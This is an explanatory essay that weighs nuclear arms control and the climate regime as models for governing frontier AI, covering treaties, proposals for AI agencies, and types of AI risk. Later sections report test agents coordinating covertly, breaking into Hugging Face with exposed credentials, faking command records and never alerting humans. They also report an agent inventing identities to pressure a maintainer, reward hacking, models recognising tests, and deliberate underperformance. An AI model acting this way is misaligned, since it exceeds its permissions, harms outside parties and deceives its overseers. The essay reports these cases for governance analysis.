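# Nuclear arms control and climate assessment as models for governing frontier AI risk

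## What the two models are and who proposed them for AI

Proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) internationally draw mainly on nuclear arms control and the climate regime. Under nuclear arms control, states agree to limit weapons and check that the limits hold. In the climate regime, a scientific panel reviews research for governments, and separate treaties record what those governments have committed to do. Each regime contains several institutions with different jobs. People who ask for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) often have in mind powers that the original lacks.

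Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that the same system that helps scientists make new drug compounds could help a terrorist make neurotoxins. Developers train such a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through specialised chips, which repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Treaty designers are interested in this measure because chips are physical goods that few countries can make. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the computing power that advanced models require.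 A finished model, however, is a file. Once its developer has released it openly, others can copy it anywhere and cheaply remove its protections. Inspectors can therefore use compute to monitor a model during training, but it is much less useful to them once copies are circulating.

### Weapons limits, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA

From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons through bilateral treaties. The last was New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed on 8 April 2010. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, with each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It also capped the total number of launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800, so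 that neither side could keep a large reserve ready to "break out" of the treaty.

These ceilings bound only two states. China has never joined an agreement limiting strategic nuclear arms, according to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit). *New START* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this left the two countries without a treaty cap on strategic weapons for the first time since 1972. In November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration contains no limits (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

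The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, serves a different purpose. It recognises five states as nuclear powers. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they keep access to civilian nuclear technology. The five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty does not limit the size of their arsenals.

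US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and it began work in 1957, before the NPT existed. Its statute tasks it with promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy and ensuring, as far as it can, that this use does not serve military ends. For the second task it runs safeguards, a system of accounting for and inspecting nuclear material in civilian use. Its inspectors visit power plants and research reactors in states without nuclear weapons to check that nobody has moved material into a weapons programme. Under New START, the United States and Russia inspected each other to count warheads, without IAEA inspectors.

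What an AI proposal would require depends greatly on which of these it copies. Under a counterpart to New START, countries such as the United States and China would limit their own strongest systems and verify each other's compliance. A counterpart to the NPT would let a few states keep such systems and bind the rest not to acquire them. A counterpart to the IAEA would be an agency that inspects the industry while it continues to operate.

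### The IPCC and the climate treaties

The climate model is the IPCC, which assesses evidence but places no obligations on governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and it has 195 member governments. Hundreds of volunteer scientists write its reports. They assess published literature, do no research for the panel, and use defined terms to show how certain each finding is. The IPCC (2024) describes the results as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. The reports may set out what different choices would lead to, but they do not tell governments what to choose.

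The obligations are in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 and two later agreements. As a framework convention, the UNFCCC sets aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later agreements. Its aim, as quoted in the Basel Convention's *The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would "prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for industrialised countries but none for China or India. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every party sets its own commitment and reports on it.

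A state can accept every line of an IPCC report without taking on any obligation. In January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would leave both the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) and the IPCC. Leaving the convention requires written notice and a year's wait, and the United Nations' depositary notice, *United States of America* (2026), gives the effective date as 27 February 2027. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* explains that the IPCC is not a treaty and has no formal exit, so a government can leave without notice by no longer attending, nominating authors or paying. US officials had already missed two plenary sessions in 2025, the first such absences since 1988. Withdrawal from the convention will formally end the US duty to report national emissions, whereas withdrawal from the IPCC ends no comparable duty. Meanwhile, 55 authors at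 US institutions are still contributing to the panel's current round of reports.

### The proposals of 2023

The best-known call for a nuclear-style agency came from the AI company OpenAI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant systems far more capable than human-level AI. They argued that governments cannot wait for an accident before acting on a technology that might threaten human existence, and gave nuclear energy as a familiar example of such a technology.

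The agency they described would have authority over any project above a set threshold of capability or resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. They hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this practicable. Companies could start voluntarily, and individual countries could then put the rules into law. Models below the threshold would not need licences or audits, and each country, rather than the agency, would decide questions such as what an AI may say.

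The founders' proposal combines two parts of the nuclear regime. Its inspectorate resembles the IAEA but would have more power over industry, since national regulators, not the IAEA, decide whether a reactor may run. The founders also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, a ceiling that most closely resembles New START.

The founders had an interest in the outcome. They wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", and they wanted oversight that would let the work continue. The motives behind the IAEA were also mixed. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology and prevent the spread of weapons, but also to legitimise nuclear development despite its risks and to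 draw public attention away from its military uses.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the idea at a press conference on 12 June 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's post (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, which he valued for its solid base of knowledge and its regulatory functions, "even if limited", but added that only member states could create one. He said norms that governments fix today would probably be out of date tomorrow, so he wanted treaties for a few red lines, such as a ban on autonomous weapons, and constantly revised codes of conduct for the rest.

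By July his list of models had grown. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls for a new UN entity modelled on the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the IPCC. The IAEA inspects, ICAO sets standards for air travel and the IPCC reviews science, so the list left open what the new entity would do. He also named three difficulties: powerful models were already available to the public, AI tools can cross borders with very little trace, and private companies lead the field.

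Afina and Lewis (2023) argued against the nuclear model in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. They pointed to two differences. Nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable danger, as Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown, whereas in June 2023 Afina and Lewis saw "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI. A bomb also requires plutonium, highly enriched uranium or tritium, which leave measurable traces that inspectors can find. AI is software with uses everywhere, so they thought safeguards like the IAEA's would fail.

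Their second argument is stronger against controlling models that have leaked than against controlling training. Afina and Lewis acknowledge that training can take heavy investment and supercomputers. Klyman and Piliero, who also advise against copying the nuclear regime, treat compute as the one aspect of AI that governments can control. An inspectorate could plausibly monitor who trains the largest models, even if it could not recall one that had leaked.

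The history behind the objections is also more complicated than critics tend to assume. Klyman and Piliero see hard lines between peaceful and military nuclear technology, and none in AI. Röhrlich replies to arguments of this sort that most proliferation crises were about where the line was, and that negotiators drew it over years of political and technical dispute. She also calls it too simple to say that the shock of 1945 persuaded leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not stop it, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build. If she is right, the lack of an agreed line in AI, or of an AI Hiroshima, is a stronger reason to doubt a quick agreement than to doubt any agreement at all.

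Afina and Lewis wanted an international agency inspired by the IPCC. It would supply governments with complete and varied data, assist negotiations and carry out long-term research. This agency, too, would differ from its model, since the IPCC does no research of its own. For the release of commercial products, they drew on the US Food and Drug Administration and proposed staged launches, audits and risk assessments.

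Governments have since done more to set up advisory bodies for AI than inspection bodies. Guterres launched a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which he announced in *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*, and the General Assembly later created a scientific panel on AI. Several countries founded national AI safety institutes, and the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. No international body has the power to inspect frontier AI.

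Calls for such a body have continued. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) appeared in September. In October, according to Antonelli's *Cientistas pedem órgão global para fiscalizar sistemas de IA avançada* (2026), about 400 scientists asked for an international body to inspect AI systems and isolate models from the internet. The same month, in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), the Russian researcher Vadim Kozyulin called an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. Afina and Lewis had said something similar three years earlier.

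### What scholars have used the nuclear comparison for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly draw on the nuclear domain. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that paired AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", then followed up their reference lists. Hatz excluded works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation for AI, or only proposed applying existing law to particular AI applications such as weapons.

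She sorted them by the problem they address. Some study the early years of a transformative technology, especially the 1940s, when scientists and statesmen first tried to control atomic energy. Others address international security and strategy. One of these adapts nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states refrain from racing to build superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's computing infrastructure. A third group covers international institutions and agreements, and the IAEA comes up most often here. The last group covers domestic safety regulation and draws lessons from nuclear power plants on risk thresholds, liability and incident reporting.

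Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ. It gives analysts terms, such as deterrence and stability, for stating exactly how competition over AI differs from the Cold War. It also provides warnings. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, failed, on one reading she cites, because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Other countries could reject a plan that froze one country's lead in AI for the same reason. The comparison also makes drastic ideas for AI easier to raise, because governments once seriously discussed giving up control of nuclear technology. With the warnings, the lesson often lies in a difference between the cases, since working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI teaches analysts something about AI.

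This is a fair but limited answer to critics who think that a list of differences settles the matter. The selection favoured authors who had found a nuclear lesson worth drawing, so the comparison was likely to look fruitful from the start. A comparison can also help people think without supplying an effective institution. The works in her sample are much less positive on that narrower question. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limitations, including the agency's own trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software. Many conclude that copying any single institution would be a mistake, and several propose combining functions of the IAEA, the IPCC and other bodies.

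## Which AI risks resemble weapons and which resemble emissions

A risk is discrete when its harm comes from an identifiable event with a traceable source, such as a nuclear explosion. It is cumulative when harm builds up from many small contributions, as with global warming. Anyone who proposes to copy the arms treaties or the climate regime for AI is therefore making an assumption about which kind of risk AI poses.

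Five questions help distinguish risks that resemble weapons from those that resemble emissions: whether the harm happens in a single event or builds up over time, how many sources it has, whether causing it takes a scarce physical input, whether investigators can trace it, and whether anyone can undo it. The answers affect which institutions could work. Inspectors need a manageable number of sites and something physical to look for. Deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish. If a harm can be undone, governments can risk learning by trial and error.

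Nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases fall on opposite sides of most of these questions, but neither fits its category perfectly. In a large nuclear war, burning cities could send enough soot into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun for years and ruin harvests in countries that took no part. Scientists still dispute how severe this "nuclear winter" would be. Nuclear tests also did cumulative harm, because fallout from many explosions built up in soil and milk until the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing above ground.

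Warming may push parts of the climate past tipping points, beyond which a change sustains itself. As an ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air, so melting can continue even if temperatures stop rising. The last question doesn't separate the two hazards well either, since much of the carbon dioxide people emit today will still be warming the planet centuries from now.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, in which a superintelligent system abruptly overwhelms humanity, with "accumulative" ones, which involve something like a tipping point. In her accumulative scenario, years of AI-driven manipulation, hacking, surveillance and job losses weaken institutions until a cyberattack on power grids across three continents sets off a collapse. She recommends central controls similar to nuclear non-proliferation for decisive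 risks, combined with a network of bodies for accumulative risks that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for danger to the whole banking system. These monitors would have to recognise when society was nearing a critical threshold, which is harder than monitoring the climate, where scientists can measure temperatures and gas concentrations. Kasirzadeh leaves the setting of thresholds to later work.

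### Six AI risks

Most lists of AI risks sort them by cause. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), for example, divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. But malicious use can mean a single catastrophe or a million small frauds, so each risk needs separate treatment.

A biological attack planned with AI's help would resemble a nuclear attack because it would be deliberate and nobody could recall the pathogen once it was spreading between people. It would also require physical resources. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker must obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical know-how.

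These bottlenecks, however, are in laboratories rather than data centres. AI supplies information, which is hard to contain once a capable model is openly available. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Few groups have had the necessary skills, but AI may increase that number, so the number of possible sources is uncertain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) suggests that one motivated person with AI might do what once took a team of experts. An engineered outbreak would also be hard to trace, because it can look natural at first and the pathogen would carry no sign of which model had helped.

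Everyday AI-enabled cybercrime resembles emissions more than weapons. Each attack is a separate event, but there are so many attackers that the losses accumulate. Bengio and colleagues cite company analyses showing that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in real operations. An attacker with access to a capable model needs no scarce material and can hide the attack's origin by routing traffic through other people's machines. Victims can often repair the damage by restoring backups and fixing the flaw, although they cannot make stolen data secret again. A state's use of AI to shut down a rival's power grid would be closer to the problems that arms control addresses.

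**Loss of control** means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In its extreme form it would be a discrete and perhaps irreversible event, which favours the comparison with nuclear weapons. So does the fact that only a few developers can train the most capable models, and that they need scarce chips to do it.

Tracing is less certain. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, covers AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could not have made such deployments highly robust, but expected this to change within months. The number of sources is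 also unclear, because if the cause lies in training methods that every developer uses, the hazard comes from a common industrial practice, as emissions do.

Job displacement is the clearest case of a cumulative risk. Thousands of employers make separate decisions, none of which matters much alone, and it is often impossible to say whether a particular person lost their job to AI or to a weak economy. So far the effect looks slow. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the writer Derek Thompson that the American economy is behaving as if AI were an ordinary new technology, with unemployment below five per cent and employment and wages rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate.

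Unemployment caused by AI differs from emissions in that a government can do a good deal about it at home, through taxes, benefits and training. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it comes from, so no country can protect itself by cutting only its own emissions. Shared evidence would help governments respond to unemployment, but they have less need for a treaty than they do with emissions.

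**Damage to public information.** Grey and Segerie use the term "epistemic erosion" for the way AI-generated content makes it harder to distinguish truth from fiction. Anyone with a model can contribute without needing a scarce input, and tracing one fake to its maker does little about the general loss of trust, which may return slowly or not at all. Occasionally, though, a single forgery could do the harm by itself. Grey and Segerie mention a fake video in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared to surrender. If enough soldiers had believed it, the harm would have come from one source.

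**Concentration of power.** The answers conflict most for this risk. Power accumulates gradually as a few companies or states gain control of the best systems, so Grey and Segerie list it among the accumulative risks. But the sources are few and easy to name, and they depend on scarce chips, as a weapons programme depends on uranium. The result could also be very hard to undo. One outcome Grey and Segerie consider is a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. An AI counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty could make a biological attack less likely, but it might worsen this risk by entrenching the few states allowed to keep the most powerful systems.

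### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during a test that OpenAI was running on its own computers. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Each agent receives software with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a string of data proving that the attack worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

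METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents involved had an impossible task, because the flaw OpenAI had assigned them gave no route to the flag. On the evening of 8 July, one of them discovered that it could create folders in a shared software store and that other agents could read the folder names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had joined in.

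Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct answer. Their written reasoning shows that they kept going because they had inferred from the benchmark's published paper that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. OpenAI was not running this check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it. Their search for clues to how the grading worked led to the attack on Hugging Face.

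On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server leak files, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code there. About 700 agents took part. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped suddenly on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later.

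Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. METR's scan of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of the agent's own commands, although the ones METR found were all small tests. The transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that Sol's analysis was misleading.

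The incident may have been an accident at one site. In its technical report, OpenAI describes "an outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents happened to combine. The figures give this some support. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved were about 22 per cent of the 898 total, but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If this is the whole explanation, the remedy is ordinary industrial safety, including staff who act on alarms. The Next Web reports that on 27 June staff traced a monitoring alert to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

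The agents' capability resembles a weapon, and OpenAI expects criminals and hostile states to use similar groups of agents deliberately. But no person or government chose this attack, so a threat of retaliation could not have deterred it. Tracing it depended on cooperation between companies. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not find Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored until 20 July, and the two companies then matched them. An outside inspector would have struggled to do this without OpenAI's records. Controls on model releases would not have helped, since about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An AI inspectorate would therefore need access to what developers run internally.

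Much of the evidence that this was a symptom of how such models are trained comes from OpenAI, although the company described it as an outlier. When OpenAI reviewed past training runs, it found that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the research model, and that successful cheats had earned rewards. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received full credit. Attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure also became more common during training, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents. OpenAI says that reward hacking, or gaming a task's scoring, occurs in all current frontier models.

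A second incident that month involved another company's model. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and a faulty prompt made some tasks appear unsolvable by legitimate means. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt cannot fully explain their behaviour.

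The break-in was an accident at one site. Its causes probably extend well beyond that site, but it is hard to say how far. Both incidents occurred during hacking tests with some safety filters switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often models would act this way in ordinary use. The terms of METR's investigation also did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. Shortly before it began its work at OpenAI, METR had called for independent researchers to examine whether such behaviour could be traced to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

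If the cause is common to the industry, inspecting one company will not be enough. Somebody will have to compare evidence from all of them, which is closer to the work of an assessment panel. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to issue short briefs on fast-moving issues. The comparison with emissions is still imperfect, because a developer that corrects its training makes its own agents safer whatever its competitors do, while a country that stops emitting remains exposed to other countries' gases.

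### Restricting builders or preparing for harm

Kapoor and Narayanan object to the nuclear model on more general grounds. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, argues that policymakers should treat AI like earlier general-purpose technologies. Their main defence against catastrophe should be resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that drastic measures based on the assumption that superintelligence will be hard to control would make matters worse.

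Their later reply to Thompson applies this to non-proliferation. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb-maker needs enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable physical bottleneck in AI. The main techniques are widely known, and they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce for longer, governments would have to restrict open models, license new releases and perhaps limit where researchers could work. Even then, one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the controls and leave an unprepared society exposed.

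They would rather see governments spend money on defence. For cybersecurity, this means paying people who find flaws and using AI to test the systems of hospitals, schools and power companies. They cite the precedent of automated tools that search for software flaws, which outperformed unaided humans years ago and were freely available, yet ended up benefiting defenders. Against biological attacks, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These biological measures are closer to nuclear practice than the word "resilience" suggests, because they control a physical bottleneck, though in the laboratory rather than the data centre.

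Thompson disagrees, arguing that AI systems develop abilities their makers did not foresee, which sets them apart from earlier technologies and can justify keeping some products off the market. A reply in Lawfare disputes that AI spreads slowly. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk, and less than 24 hours later the US military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude when starting its operations in Iran. This is a good argument against expecting armed forces to adopt AI at the pace of private companies. It is a weaker argument against resilience, because Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

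In undated slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up preparations for catastrophic risk with the words "We have work to do but we're on track." He and Kapoor are less optimistic in their reply to Thompson. They expect that AI may again give attackers the upper hand for a time, call government efforts at resilience "underwhelming" and doubt that Washington can manage the patient coordination their approach needs. They also accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their main aim has not changed, but they are now fairly close to supporters of modest controls.

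The objection is strongest for everyday cyberattacks, which have many sources, need no scarce input and do mostly repairable damage. Ordinary defences helped in both July incidents: Hugging Face cut the agents off, and a human reviewer rejected the malicious code. The objection is much weaker for loss of control, because the danger may first appear inside the few companies with enough chips to train the most capable models, and a lead of a few months would be long enough for a great deal to go wrong. Resilience also depends on society surviving to recover, which it might not in the worst cases.

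## How settled the science was for climate and how settled it is for AI

When governments founded the IPCC in 1988, climate scientists had settled only some of the main questions. They understood how carbon dioxide warms the planet and had thirty years of precise measurements of its concentration in the air. They could not yet show that the gas had caused any of the warming they observed, and they knew little about which regions would suffer or what the damage would cost. One objection to an AI version of the IPCC is that AI researchers still disagree about whether the worst risks are real, whereas climate scientists had settled the main questions by the time the panel began work, but this overstates how much climate scientists knew.

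### What climate scientists knew, and when

Physicists established in the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, the form in which the Earth's surface gives off heat. Continuous measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide began in 1958. In July 1979, nine scientists chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney assessed the existing forecasts of warming for the US National Academy of Sciences. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, stated that the concentration had risen from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to about 334 in 1979. Over the same period, people had released some 78 billion tons of carbon by burning fossil fuels, and the amount in the air had grown by 42 billion tons.

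The group did not consider itself competent to predict how human society would develop, and so how much fuel people would burn. It asked a narrower question: if carbon dioxide doubled, how much would the planet eventually warm? The Earth warms until it radiates away the extra heat that the gas traps, so the calculation has two parts:

*warming = extra heat trapped ÷ extra heat radiated for each degree of warming*

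Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 4 watts per square metre. Charney and colleagues were fairly confident of this figure to within 25 per cent, because researchers had checked the methods against laboratory measurements and satellite data. It was much harder to estimate how much warming this would cause. If nothing else changed, the planet would warm by a little over 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat, and clouds and ice change too. The group put the most probable warming near 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

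The top of that range is three times the bottom. The more realistic models of the day gave 2 to 3.5°C, and the group used its own judgement to widen the range. Further research was slow to narrow it, and in 2013 the IPCC again gave 1.5 to 4.5°C as the likely range. The group did rule out a negligible effect, having looked for any overlooked process that could cancel the warming and found none.

Forty years later, Nicholls judged in *The Charney Report* (2019) that the group had predicted climate change accurately. Its physics could be right whenever carbon dioxide doubled, but the date of doubling depended on how much fossil fuel people used. The group estimated that the gas would double by about 2030 if use kept growing by 4 per cent a year, 15 to 20 years later if it grew by 2 per cent, and not until well into the twenty-second century if it stayed level.

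Two meetings in the Austrian town of Villach made the question an international one. The first produced a document, published in 1981, that the National Academies called authoritative and expected to guide coordinated research. At the second, in October 1985, scientists from 29 countries concluded that the world could warm more in the first half of the twenty-first century than at any time in human history. They had included methane and other gases in the calculation, so the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide could arrive sooner, as early as the 2030s.

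The IPCC's first report, in 1990, sorted its claims by how sure its authors were. The claims they could "calculate with confidence", as quoted in a column by Donella Meadows, included that stabilising most greenhouse gases at their 1990 levels would require cutting emissions by over 60 per cent. A prediction of about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions continued unchecked appeared under a weaker heading, "based on current models we predict".

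Evidence of a human effect on the climate was weaker still. The world had warmed by about as much as the models implied, but natural variation could have produced a change of the same size. The report therefore called unequivocal detection of the human effect unlikely for a decade or more. One chapter, which Reason's *Climate Sensitivity* quotes, took a further 0.5°C of warming as a possible threshold for detection and projected that the world would reach it between 2002 and 2047.

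Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, three years before the IPCC's second report concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. Researchers reached that conclusion partly by comparing observed temperature changes with the patterns expected from different causes. Greenhouse gases, for example, should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. The economic cost was still very uncertain. The studies the panel reviewed in 1995 put the damage from a tonne of carbon at anywhere from $5 to $125.

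So the treaty came three years before the finding that people now think of as settled. In 1992, negotiators already had a gas that any country could measure, an agreed explanation of why it mattered, and a range of forecasts, all of which predicted some warming.

### What researchers can measure in AI

Two international reports review the evidence on AI. Bengio and colleagues published the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, followed in July. The reports agree on a good deal, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent of each other. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI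 Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites that report on several central points, including the problem of acting without enough evidence.

The evidence that AI is becoming more capable is strong. The United Nations panel reports that the best models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to around 95 per cent. It also cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs, doubles every four to seven months. By November, METR, which devised that measure, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

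None of these numbers tracks harm from AI the way parts per million of carbon dioxide tracks trapped heat. More carbon dioxide traps more heat, wherever the gas came from and whatever anyone intended, whereas a more capable model may or may not cause more harm. The UN panel reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, went from fixing 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025 to fixing 423 in April 2026, after it began using advanced models to look for them. An attacker with the same models could have found many of the same flaws, so the increase is evidence of a dangerous capability as well as of a browser becoming safer.

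*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It describes capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. A benchmark, or standardised test, can indicate that a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use that ability or how much damage would follow.

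Benchmarks also become less useful once every leading model scores close to 100 per cent, because the scores no longer show which model is more capable. Models may also have memorised the answers from their training data. Anyone with the right instrument can sample the air, but AI companies design most safety tests of their own products, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

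### Models that recognise tests

Testing AI also poses a problem that has no equivalent in climate science. Bengio and colleagues found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Since models can also deceive, the UN panel warns that one might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either because someone instructed it to or on its own.

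Carbon dioxide absorbs the same wavelengths whether or not anyone is measuring it. Climate instruments make errors, but scientists can reduce random errors by taking more readings and find systematic ones by comparing different instruments. If an AI model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, the test itself causes the error.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and the model behaves safely in every one. If the tests are a fair sample of real use, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000. If the model recognised all of them as tests, the developer has learned only how it behaves in tests, and running another 10,000 such tests won't help. The results could make the model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. It might hide bad behaviour from its testers, but it might also do things it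 would avoid in real use because it thinks it is in an exercise. This is one reason the July hacking incidents are hard to interpret.

One way round this is to look inside a model, for instance by training a separate program to predict from the model's internal activity whether it is being honest. Outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the company gives them much deeper access than usual. Another way is to track what models do after release, which is closer to measuring the atmosphere itself. But the UN panel notes that developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, and they cannot see how people use downloaded models.

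### From capability to harm

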